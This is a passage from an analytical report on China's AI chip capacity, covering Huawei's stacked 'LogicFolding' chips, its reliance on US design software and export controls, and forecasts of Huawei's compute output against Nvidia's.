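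Huawei plans to raise the transistor density of its phone chips slowly to 292 million per square millimetre in 2030, then sharply to 400 million in 2031. Two full layers at the old density would hold about 310 million, so the jump needs a third layer, a tighter layout or both. Two layers can be bonded face to face, but a third has to connect through the back of one of them. That takes many more TSVs, and the tools for filling them are the most tightly controlled. He Tingbo's paper is less specific about the date than her speech. It projects a rise towards 400 million and beyond sometime between 2026 and 2035.

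Huawei's roadmap of 17 September 2026 didn't bring any of this forward. Besides the Ascend 960DT, the company moved up only the 960PR, by one quarter to the third quarter of 2027, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The 970 and 980 are still due in 2028 and 2029, and the report gives no new date for the 990 or for folding in Ascend chips. An earlier launch also does little to ease Huawei's supply shortage. The company admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

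### What happens to the yield?

A manufacturer that bonds whole wafers can't choose which dies end up together. If 70% of the dies on each wafer work, both dies work in 70% of 70%, or 49%, of two-die stacks. That is tolerable for a phone chip. For an 800 square millimetre die with a 12% yield, both dies work in only about 1% of stacks.

The alternative is to test the dies, cut up at least one of the wafers and bond only good dies together. The table shows how many working stacks two wafers would give at Epoch AI's assumed defect density, ignoring waste at the wafer's edge and failures in bonding.

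| Size of each die | Yield of one die | Working stacks, untested | Stacks from two wafers, untested | Stacks from two wafers, tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70% | 49% | 253 | 361 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% | 22 | 62 |
| 800 mm² (near the limit) | 12% | about 1% | 1 | 11 |

Testing dies before stacking them gives a phone chip maker about 40% more working stacks, but it gives a maker of the largest dies eight or nine times as many. Huawei can therefore do without this testing for phone chips now, but will need it much more for its larger Ascend AI chips.

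Testing dies before bonding makes it harder to achieve the fine spacing that makes Huawei's folding worthwhile, because the good dies must then be placed individually. He Tingbo writes that machines for placing single dies are still accurate only to about a micrometre, while wafer bonding can use the much finer alignment of a chip fab. Half of a folded circuit is also hard to test alone, because many of its signals end at pads that lead to the missing half. Designers can add test circuits to each layer, but these take up space and can't check everything.

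Folding lowers yield less if Huawei uses it to shrink a chip's footprint instead of adding silicon. An 800 square millimetre circuit split into two 400 square millimetre layers has the same total area exposed to defects, so its yield stays at about 12% before bonding losses. SMIC would have to cut its defect density from 0.26 to about 0.09 per square centimetre for half of these stacks to work if the layers aren't tested before bonding. Spare circuits would reduce the cut needed, since an AI chip has many identical blocks and can work with a few turned off.

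Huawei reports a bonding yield of "~100%" when it includes spare connections. This figure appears to measure the joints rather than the share of stacks that contain two good dies. Huawei has so far used the folded chip only in expensive phones, and a poor yield is one possible reason.

### Heat and power

Stacking puts more transistors under each square millimetre of cooling surface, and heat from one layer has to pass through the other to escape. But Huawei says its folded chip runs cooler. The NPU, the part that runs AI models, uses 66% less power than its predecessor at the same performance, and 73% less per square millimetre.

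Those two figures also show where much of the saving came from. Power per area could fall further than power only if the NPU's footprint grew, by about a quarter. With two layers, the new NPU has roughly 2.5 times as much silicon as the old one. Huawei used it to add more processing cores and ran them all slowly at a low voltage, which saves energy because a chip's power rises with the square of its voltage:

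$$P = \alpha \times C \times V^2 \times f$$

C is the capacitance of the wires and transistors, V the voltage, f the clock frequency and α the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle.

A data centre has little reason to run an expensive accelerator that slowly. At full speed, the folded NPU does 2.4 times as much work as its predecessor, at 0.70 volts instead of 0.55. If its throughput rises in line with its clock, its power compared with the old NPU's is roughly

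$$0.34 \times \left(\frac{0.70}{0.55}\right)^2 \times 2.4 \approx 1.3$$

The folded chip is more efficient, doing 2.4 times the work for about a third more power. By the same calculation, its power per square millimetre is about 5% above the old chip's, and He Tingbo confirms that it is higher at full speed. But the folded chip also uses 2.5 times the silicon, so each wafer provides no more computing power. On this evidence, folding could give Huawei faster and more efficient AI chips without increasing the total computing power it gets from SMIC.

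An Ascend chip also gives off much more heat than a phone chip, which draws perhaps 10 watts. If an accelerator with 800 square millimetres of logic drew 500 watts, it would give off about 62 watts per square centimetre, compared with 7 for a 137 square millimetre phone chip. A second layer drawing the same power would double that to 125. Liquid cooling can remove far more heat than a phone can, but the buried layer would still run hotter. Designers can avoid placing the busiest circuits in one layer directly above those in the other, as Huawei did in the Kirin.

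Supplying the power is difficult too. Drawing 500 watts at 0.8 volts requires a current of 625 amps. Current for the far layer has to pass through the near one, and the TSVs that carry it take up space that transistors could use.

Stacked logic would also need data faster. If a square die becomes twice as wide, its area quadruples but its edges, where HBM connects, only double in length. Stacking a second layer of logic worsens the mismatch by adding computing power but no edge. Huawei eventually plans to bond memory directly above or below the logic, which would let the number of connections grow with the area. This would need a new kind of memory, and Chinese companies are still learning to make HBM3E.

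Huawei's competitors will stack logic too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to ship in 2028 with two layers made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, giving more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. The Ascend 970, due the same year, would have about 137 million in its single layer. Even if Huawei reaches 400 million in 2031, its chips will be less dense than those Nvidia is expected to sell in 2028.

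## How much does design software hold China back?

Design software currently does little to limit how many AI chips China makes. Huawei has kept designing chips since 2019, when the US government restricted American sales to it, and a fab can make any number of wafers from one finished design. China's dependence on foreign design software matters more for future chips. Three US-based suppliers still have most of the Chinese market, and no Chinese company sells a complete set of digital tools that can compete with theirs for advanced chips.

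### From code to a layout

A large AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, far too many to draw by hand. Engineers describe in code what the circuit should do, and then work through several stages with different programs:

1. They simulate the code to find logical mistakes. Chip designers call this functional verification.
2. A synthesis program turns the code into logic gates and looks for ways to do the same job with fewer or faster ones.
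3. Placement and routing programs choose a position for every gate and draw the wires between them. They also lay out the "clock tree", a branching network that carries the timing signal to the flip-flops, small circuits that each store one bit.
4. Analysis programs estimate how long each signal takes and how much power each part of the chip draws. If a signal is too slow, the engineers go back to an earlier stage.
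5. Physical verification programs check the layout against the fab's rules for widths and spacings, and check that it still matches the intended circuit.

The fourth stage shows why the software needs data from the fab. A signal travelling from one flip-flop to the next has to arrive within one clock period, T:

$$T \geq t_{\text{flip-flops}} + t_{\text{gates}} + t_{\text{wires}}$$

At 2 gigahertz, the clock period is 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If the software estimates 50 picoseconds for the flip-flops, 270 for the gates and 150 for the wires, the total is 470 and the design passes. But if the real wires take 50% longer than the fab's data suggested, they take 225 picoseconds and the total is 545. The finished chip can run at only about 1.8 gigahertz.

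Fabs get these figures by measuring test wafers and supply them in the process design kit, together with the layout rules and a library of ready-made gates. Multipatterning adds rules, such as where a designer can cut the finest lines. When a fab changes its process to improve yield, designers may need a new version of the kit. Synopsys warns in its fiscal 2025 annual report that its products would become less attractive if it lost access to the processes of major foundries.

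### Who supplies the software?

Synopsys has 31% of the world market for chip design software, Cadence 30% and Siemens EDA 13%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's 'LogicFolding' architecture*. That article puts their combined share in China above 80%, while MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025) puts it above 70%. Market shares probably understate China's independence a little, because they leave out tools that companies such as Huawei build for their own use.

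Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier, and its smaller rival Primarius have made progress in physical verification and in tools for analogue and mixed-signal circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as those in power supplies. But the logic die of an AI chip is almost entirely digital, and Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese company has a full set of digital design tools that can compete at advanced nodes.

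Chinese design tools can handle finer processes at some steps than at others. When Empyrean listed its shares in 2022, it said that its circuit simulator worked at 5 nm but that its other analogue tools supported only 28 nm. In March 2023 Huawei's Eric Xu said that the company and its Chinese partners had developed design tools for 14 nm and above, a range that does not include the 7 nm-class processes SMIC uses for Ascend chips. Both statements are more than three years old, so the tools may well have improved.

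Empyrean's recent purchases show where it is still weak. It plans to buy control of Easy-Logic, which specializes in making digital logic more efficient, for about 219 million yuan (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps*). It is also trying to fill gaps in verification and in placement and routing, which are central parts of digital design (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*).

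Buying the missing programs is quicker than writing them, but they also have to work together. If the placement program and the timing program estimate delays differently, for example, engineers can spend weeks fixing problems that don't exist. Synopsys has about 28,000 employees, three-quarters of them engineers, and even it warns investors that integrating acquired products is difficult. (That number includes Ansys, a maker of engineering simulation software that Synopsys bought in July 2025.)

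### The 2022 control on gate-all-around software

In August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted software "specially designed" for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate completely surrounds the channels that carry the current, so it can switch them off more reliably. The control covers programs that take a design from code to layout or optimise its power or timing, whether or not the supplier includes a fab's process design kit.

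Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, had agreed on the control in December 2021. This made it harder for Chinese buyers to get around the American rule by buying elsewhere, although there were few other suppliers anyway.

It wasn't obvious which programs the rule covered, because suppliers sell design software in modules, and the same module may work for several types of transistor. The bureau acknowledged that it could be hard to establish whether software was "specially designed" and asked the industry which features were particular to gate-all-around chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens asked how the definition applied to software that customers also use for other transistors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022).

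The rule has had little effect on the chips China can make at home, because SMIC's advanced processes still use the older fin-shaped transistors. For now it mainly affects Chinese companies that want to design chips for the newest foreign processes. It will matter more if SMIC adopts gate-all-around transistors.

### The six-week restriction of 2025

The second restriction was much broader. On 23 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply two general categories of design software and technology if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. The bureau cited the risk of military use, according to Cadence's filing, quoted by TipRanks. Siemens received a letter dated the same day. Synopsys received one on 29 May and suspended its financial guidance (Synopsys, 2025).

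Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) points out that the government imposed the restriction by letter. It didn't have to draft and publish a rule, and it could withdraw the letters just as easily, which it did within six weeks. On 2 July 2025 Synopsys announced that the restriction had ended with immediate effect and that it was restoring its Chinese customers' access. A day later, Hemmelgarn (2025) said in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* that Siemens had already restored full access and resumed sales and support.

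The United States lifted the restriction as part of a trade deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025). Tom's Hardware links the deal to rare-earth materials, which China supplies. If China can use those supplies to get a software restriction lifted, how long any future restriction lasts will depend partly on how long the United States can do without them.

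There is little public evidence of what Chinese designers did during those weeks. Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* mentions reports that Synopsys might suspend services and stop taking new orders in China. Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, later said the restriction had made customers hesitate over long-term investments, according to DIGITIMES. But he was explaining poor sales of ready-made circuit blocks, and he also blamed problems at a large foundry customer.

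The sales figures don't isolate the effect either. Synopsys's revenue from China fell by 22% in fiscal 2025, excluding Ansys, according to PolicyRisk. But Visible Alpha reports a 29% fall, apparently in the quarter ending in April, before any of the letters arrived. Earlier export controls and a weak market had probably already hurt sales.

Since then, some customers have changed suppliers, and even a short cutoff can lead a customer to look for a second one. Futurum Group's *Synopsys Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Highlight Resilient Demand, Ansys Integration* reports that Synopsys's managers saw Chinese companies gaining market share where export restrictions apply.

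US policy has since turned to other parts of the supply chain. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and makes it harder for foreign fabs to accept advanced designs from companies that the US government hasn't approved. None of the main changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) restricts design software. A Chinese company can therefore have the best American design software and still be unable to get its chip made at TSMC.

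### How well would a software ban last?

Six weeks is too short to test a ban, because designing an advanced chip takes years. Huawei is a better test, because American suppliers have needed licences to sell it software or support since May 2019. It has still designed several generations of Kirin and Ascend chips since then.

It is unclear how much of this Huawei did with old copies of design software, unauthorised copies or its own tools. *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, by TechInsights, calls the progress of China's design software companies the biggest unknown in Huawei's plans. Huawei has far more money and engineers than most Chinese chip designers, so a small company might cope much worse.

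Customers usually rent design software for a few years, and existing copies stop working when the licence file expires. But people can break that protection and then duplicate the cracked software many times.

Restricted software can also reach China through the supplier itself. The US government put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in February 2015 because of its supercomputers. On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed employees about the need for licences, according to the Department of Justice. Cadence later admitted that its employees had installed design hardware on the university's campus, and that university staff had downloaded software from its portal while the company knew about the listing (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million.

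A pirated program comes without updates or support from its developer. It may lack features for a new process, and its users have to find and work around bugs themselves. The developer and the fab usually certify a program together by comparing its predictions with measurements from test chips. SMIC can write its own process files for an old American program, but it has to do more of the certification alone. This burden is growing because, according to SemiAnalysis, SMIC increasingly relies on adjusting the design and the process to each other.

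If the software misses a fault, the fab has to make new masks and process another batch of wafers, which is expensive and takes months. Software that lays out chips less efficiently also wastes silicon. If a weaker placement program increased the area of the Ascend 950's logic die by a tenth, from 400 to 440 square millimetres, Huawei would get about 51 working dies from each wafer instead of 62, or 18% fewer, even with no change at SMIC. This estimate uses the defect density implied by Epoch AI's yield assumption.

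If Huawei lost all its design software tomorrow, SMIC could keep making the Ascend 950 from the existing masks. The damage would come later, when Huawei's next chips arrived late or performed worse than planned, and by then Huawei might have found replacement software. A fab that loses scanners, by contrast, may lose output almost immediately, and it needs other machines to get it back.

### New tools for stacked logic

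Old copies of design software help least with designs that the software's developers never planned for, such as those that use LogicFolding, Huawei's method of dividing a circuit between stacked layers. The programs that Synopsys and Cadence sell for stacked chips connect separate dies inside a package, but Huawei needs a placement and routing program that can split the logic inside a single circuit between layers and optimise the layers together.

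This is a much larger search. With two layers, the program can assign one gate to a layer in 2 ways, two gates in 4 ways and 100 gates in about 10³⁰ ways, before it chooses where in each layer to put them. It also has to account for heat.

Peking University announced a prototype for this in May 2026, two days after Huawei presented LogicFolding. It treats all the layers as one structure from the start. In early tests on open-source circuits, it shortened total internal wiring by 30% compared with conventional software. That is promising, but those circuits were much easier to handle than a commercial AI chip. For a commercial chip, the program would also need detailed data from SMIC. Tom's Hardware notes that chipmakers expect to see thousands of "tape-outs", finished designs sent to a fab, before they trust a tool.

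*Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (Caixin, 2026) reports that the lack of mature software for stacking limits LogicFolding for now. Of about 50 million connections between the layers, only 5 to 10 million carry signals, while the rest help distribute power. Better software might let more of them carry signals, although the chip will still need many for power. Epoch AI also lists design software among the advances Huawei still needs to reach its 2031 density target.

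An American ban would slow work on folded chips less than work on ordinary chips, because Huawei can't simply buy a finished American program for designing folded ones. Chinese software developers also start less far behind in this area, and they have a customer that is already making folded chips. But they still have to test their software on real designs, which is slow.

### What AI-written software may change

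AI could help China replace design software faster than it can replace scanners, because the software is mostly code and many of its results are easy to check automatically. A program can often prove that two versions of a circuit do the same thing, and it can check whether a layout breaks a spacing rule. AI agents could therefore try thousands of changes to a placement program and keep the ones that shorten wires without causing errors. A company with a working copy of a foreign program could also compare that program's results with its own program's results on the same design.

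Synopsys tells investors that AI could disrupt its business model and existing products. It can also use AI to improve its software, so Chinese suppliers may not catch up. But to be useful to Huawei, they only need tools that work well on SMIC's processes, even if Synopsys has better tools for TSMC's newest ones.

Designers need to check a new design program against measurements from real chips before they can trust it, and writing the code faster won't produce those measurements. For SMIC's existing processes, Huawei can run old designs through the new program and compare its predictions with chips it has already made. For a new process or a new kind of stack, there are no earlier chips to compare against, so engineers have to make test chips and wait for them. If a new tool needed three years of programming followed by a year of test chips, cutting the programming to six months would reduce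 the total from four years to a year and a half, two-thirds of which would be spent on the test chips.

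## When could Chinese AI chip output close the gap?

Chinese companies almost certainly won't match Nvidia's yearly output of AI computing power by 2030. Whether they can in the 2030s depends partly on their own factories and partly on how fast Nvidia keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

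Epoch AI estimates how many chips each company makes and multiplies that number by the chips' speed. It measures speed in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. Huawei's older Ascend 910C has no native support for 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds for that chip.

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
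| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is nearly seven times as fast. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the total computing power of Huawei's output is 6% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's total can be roughly rebuilt from the published speeds of its chips:

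| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |

Huawei's old 910C chip provides more computing power than the new 950 because its logic dies are much larger. The 910C accounts for 29% of Huawei's chips in 2026 but 38% of their computing power. It uses foreign memory that is running out, so Huawei will soon have to replace more than a third of the computing power it produces to keep the total from falling.

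Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025 has some outside support. The market research firm IDC counted 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China that year, according to Wallstreetcn. In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many AI chips, to over 370 customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that he didn't say how many chips each one contains. If all were the 384-chip system Huawei introduced in 2025, they would hold at least 384,000 chips, which fits Epoch AI's numbers.

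The gap is far wider if Huawei uses only domestic HBM. It could equip 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with that memory in 2026, equal to about 120,000 H100s, so Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times as large. Huawei's output may be even lower, given CXMT's recent delays. But this comparison excludes the 950PR, whose slower memory probably comes from CXMT too. Including it raises Huawei's total to about 500,000 H100-equivalents and narrows the gap to about 46 times.

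### What the comparison leaves out

Huawei supplied half of the roughly 1.65 million Chinese AI cards that IDC counted in 2025. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped 265,000, while Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 each. Many of the other companies' cards are probably weaker than Huawei's, since Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces 80% of China's domestic computing power. Total Chinese output in 2026 would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if Huawei's share is 80%, or 1.8 million if it is half.

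Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026, and much of the rest goes to competitors such as Google and AMD. If every company got as much computing power from each gigabyte of HBM as Nvidia does, world output would be about 44 million H100-equivalents. That is 25 to 40 times the Chinese total, so counting the other companies on both sides doesn't narrow the gap.

Imports don't count as Chinese output, but they add to the computing power Chinese companies can use. IDC found that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, more than all Chinese suppliers together. That count probably includes many weaker cards, because Epoch AI puts Nvidia's worldwide sales of AI chips at only 4.5 million. Legal imports of good chips have since been small. 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales of H200 chips to China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre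 revenue, or under $890 million, in the quarter to July 2026.

Chips also last for years, so a country's stock of them changes more slowly than its yearly output. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, only a fivefold gap. If China had to rely on its own factories, its share of the stock would fall towards its much smaller share of new production.

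Epoch AI's measure also doesn't account for software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In one test, SemiAnalysis got almost five times as many tokens from the same Nvidia rack with one program for running models as with another. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the gap in useful work is probably wider than the gap in peak speed. Better software could narrow that gap without any new fabs. DeepSeek has since released tools that let developers use one programming interface for Huawei and Nvidia chips, according to 虎嗅网.

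Huawei's gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model writes its answers. If Huawei uses only domestic HBM, the gap in 2026 is 71-fold by this measure instead of nearly 200-fold.

### Why the limit moves from memory to logic

Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors:

$$\text{output gap} = \text{gap in usable HBM} \times \text{gap in computing power per gigabyte}$$

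| | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | nearly 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

The gap in usable HBM should narrow by 2028 if CXMT expands as SemiAnalysis expects. Huawei's output of AI chips with domestic HBM would then rise roughly eightfold, to about 1 million H100-equivalents.

Meanwhile, Nvidia will get much more computing power from each gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, to perform 38,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second with 256 gigabytes. Huawei's planned Ascend 960 would perform about 4,000 trillion with 288 gigabytes. Nvidia can put more arithmetic circuits beside the same amount of memory because TSMC's transistors are about twice as dense as SMIC's and TSMC's packages hold more silicon.

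Pairing more logic with each gigabyte of memory would take more of SMIC's wafers. Huawei's Richard Yu has said China's advanced fabs already can't make enough chips for both phones and AI, according to 虎嗅网.

More memory would help, but it would not be enough to close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. The scenario is implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price.

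The factor of nine depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in the Rubin Ultra, which it may not have decided yet. Nvidia originally planned 1 terabyte but is now considering as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce. If the chip had 1 terabyte and the same speed, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be less than threefold. Nvidia could then build far fewer chips from its memory supply, and the total gap would be about 30 times instead of 100.

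### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI made a rough calculation for 2030 using generous assumptions. It assumed that Chinese memory makers would start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, although some estimates put the figure at 1.4 million. They would use 30% of the wafers for HBM, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. It also assumed that Huawei would make only the Ascend 980, with eight times the speed of the 950 and 384 gigabytes of memory. Both numbers are guesses because Huawei hasn't published the chip's specifications.

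Huawei would then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. With 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month and everything else unchanged, Huawei would produce about 8 million to 13 million.

Either result would be a huge increase for China. Output based on domestic HBM would have to more than triple every year for four years to grow from 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to 12 million in 2030. Huawei would still produce less in 2030 than Nvidia does in 2026.

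### A moving target

The optimistic case compares Huawei's output in 2030 with Nvidia's in 2028, but Nvidia's output is unlikely to stop growing after 2028. The table shows the gap in 2030 if Nvidia produces 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Huawei produces 12 million to 18 million two years later.

| Nvidia's yearly growth after 2028 | Nvidia's output in 2030 | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
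| None | 100 million | 6–8 times |
| 1.5 times | 225 million | 13–19 times |
| 2.1 times | 440 million | 24–37 times |
| 2.5 times | 625 million | 35–52 times |

Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia's output will grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year between 2026 and 2028. If that rate continued, Huawei would be about as far behind in 2030 as it is now, even in the optimistic case.

To catch up, the follower has to grow faster than the leader by enough to close the whole gap in the time available:

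$$\text{follower's growth} = \text{leader's growth} \times \text{gap}^{1/\text{years}}$$

If the leader's output grows 2.5 times a year, a follower 25 times behind has to grow about 4.8 times a year to catch up in five years, or about 3.4 times a year to catch up in ten. The table also shows the growth required if the leader grows more slowly, or if the follower starts 190 times behind, as Huawei does if it uses only domestic HBM.

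| Leader's yearly growth | 25 times behind, five years | 25 times behind, ten years | 190 times behind, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 times | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 2.1 times | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 times | 4.8 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Growth of 2.5 times a year is a reasonable assumption for the near future. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was 117% higher in the quarter to July 2026 than a year earlier, and its chips also deliver more speed per dollar over time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the chips' 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while launch prices took about five years to double. By comparison, the number of chips Huawei produces will rise about 1.9 times in 2026.

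But no company can grow this fast for long. After five years at that rate, Nvidia's output would be almost 100 times as large, or more than 2 billion H100-equivalents a year. At some point Nvidia will run short of fabs, electricity or customers with enough money. China's best chance of catching up comes after that, because Chinese companies could keep growing for some years before reaching the same limits.

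### Two schedules

China is building more fabs that use DUV scanners and pairing their chips with domestic HBM. It is also developing EUV scanners to make chips closer to Nvidia's, but the first approach will produce results much sooner.

| Step with DUV and domestic HBM | Likely date | Can overlap with | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM expansion | End of 2028, or a year or more later | New logic fabs, packaging | Better HBM yields |
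| New 7 and 5 nm-class fabs at full output | 2029–2031 | Memory, packaging | Enough scanners |
| Packages with many logic dies | 2028–2030 | Memory, logic fabs | Better packaging yields |
| Accelerators in much larger numbers | 2029–2031 | – | All three steps above |
| First Ascend chip with stacked logic | 2030 or later | All of the above | Experience with phone chips |

The first three steps can happen at the same time, so the slowest of them determines the date, and the schedule is much shorter than the sum of its steps. If CXMT's new HBM supply reached Huawei in 2029 but the new logic fabs weren't finished until 2031, Huawei would have spare memory for two years.

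Chips made with DUV lithography need a lot of silicon. The estimate that 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year would take about 5,000 logic wafers a month was based on a 35% die yield. The table extends the estimate to larger outputs and to the 59% yield that SMIC would get by halving its defect density.

| Yearly output in H100-equivalents | Comparable to | Logic wafers per month, 35% yield | Logic wafers per month, 59% yield |
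|---|---|---|---|
| 12–18 million | Huawei in the optimistic 2030 case | 80,000–120,000 | 48,000–71,000 |
| 23 million | Nvidia in 2026 | 153,000 | 91,000 |
| 100 million | Nvidia in 2028 | 665,000 | 397,000 |

At current yields, the optimistic 2030 case could take most or all of the 100,000 advanced wafers a month that China reportedly wants for all its chips. SMIC's next process would reduce the number of wafers needed by about a sixth if it yielded as well as the current one. Unless SMIC raised its yields, matching Nvidia's 2028 output with such chips would take more than the 600,000 wafers a month that some sources mention as a goal for 2030.

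Suppose Huawei's output reaches 1 million H100-equivalents with domestic HBM in 2028. It would then pass Nvidia's 2026 level in 2031 if it tripled every year, or in 2033 if it doubled every year. The DUV schedule could therefore put China five to seven years behind Nvidia in quantity, and its chips would use more electricity for the same work.

EUV has a longer schedule, and more of its steps have to follow one another.

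| Step with EUV | Faster case | At ASML's pace | Can overlap with | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner good enough for production | 2033–2035 | 2038–2040 | DUV expansion, fab buildings, work on masks and resists | A working prototype |
| A first fleet of about 19 scanners | About two years later | About two years later | Work on yields | A final design and parts in volume |
| Dependable yields | Two to three years after the first production scanner | The same | Building the fleet | Production scanners |
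| Leading-edge AI chips in volume | 2035–2038 | 2040–2043 | – | All of the above |

The two-to-three-year estimate for yields is partly a judgement based on the trouble Samsung and Intel had with new processes. SMIC could be faster if it used EUV for only a few layers of a familiar process, or slower because its engineers would be new to EUV.

A delay to the light source or mirrors would push back everything after it, however many fab buildings were ready.

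If EUV arrives late, the memory from CXMT, the packaging lines and the engineers SMIC trained during the DUV work would still be useful for EUV-made chips. Chinese companies would already be making AI chips in large numbers by then, so they might need the new scanners mainly to get more chips from each wafer and use less power.

### Huawei's faster roadmap and other forecasts

Huawei now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in early 2027, which should narrow Nvidia's lead in speed per chip. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, based on a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950. If the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei promises, Rubin will be about nine times as fast as Huawei's best chip.

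Switching to the 960DT may not increase total output, though. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT. A million gigabytes of HBM is enough for about 10,400 of those 950DTs, which together have the computing power of 5,300 H100s. The same memory would supply only about 3,500 960DTs. If each is twice as fast as a 950DT, they would equal 3,500 H100s. As long as HBM is the scarcest part, switching would therefore reduce the total peak computing power of the chips Huawei can make by a third. Huawei may still prefer the 960DT, because its memory is 2.4 times as fast and it can run larger models.

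The 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, could help more. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that the chip's 4-bit speed is double what had been expected. If that means 8,000 trillion operations a second, Huawei will reach the speed it had planned for the Ascend 970 about a year early. But Epoch AI's comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic, where the improvement may be smaller.

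Huawei also cut its planned Ascend 960 supernode from 15,488 chips to 4,096. An expert cited in 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) attributes this to shortages of HBM and manufacturing capacity. That is plausible, but Huawei may also have found the larger system too hard to build. Even Nvidia had trouble manufacturing racks with 72 chips.

Some observers expect China to catch up sooner. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" (Blablová and Rahman). He was lobbying Washington to let Nvidia sell chips in China, so he had a reason to play up the competition. In *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang says Chinese chip technology has begun to catch up with world standards "in most areas", but he gives no date or output forecast. In the same article, the economist Liu Gang says China still lags in advanced manufacturing,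 which matters most here.

Blablová and Rahman gave the optimists better evidence. They found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown about 24% a year since 2017, compared with 13% for foreign ones, and thought the next generation might catch up. But Huawei's 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, and the 960DT will have less than half of Rubin's. At the growth rates they reported, closing a twofold gap would take more than seven years. They also argued that China would stay at least one generation behind unless export controls weakened or it solved several technical problems unusually quickly, and this has held up well so far.

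The AI Futures Project expects China to make its own AI chips in significant numbers in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls as poorly as before. Strict enforcement that also covered key equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. The early 2030s date fits the DUV schedule, but a delay until the late 2030s is hard to reconcile with China's progress since the forecast, unless Chinese fabs lose the use of foreign scanners they already have.

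## Do export controls delay self-sufficiency or speed it up?

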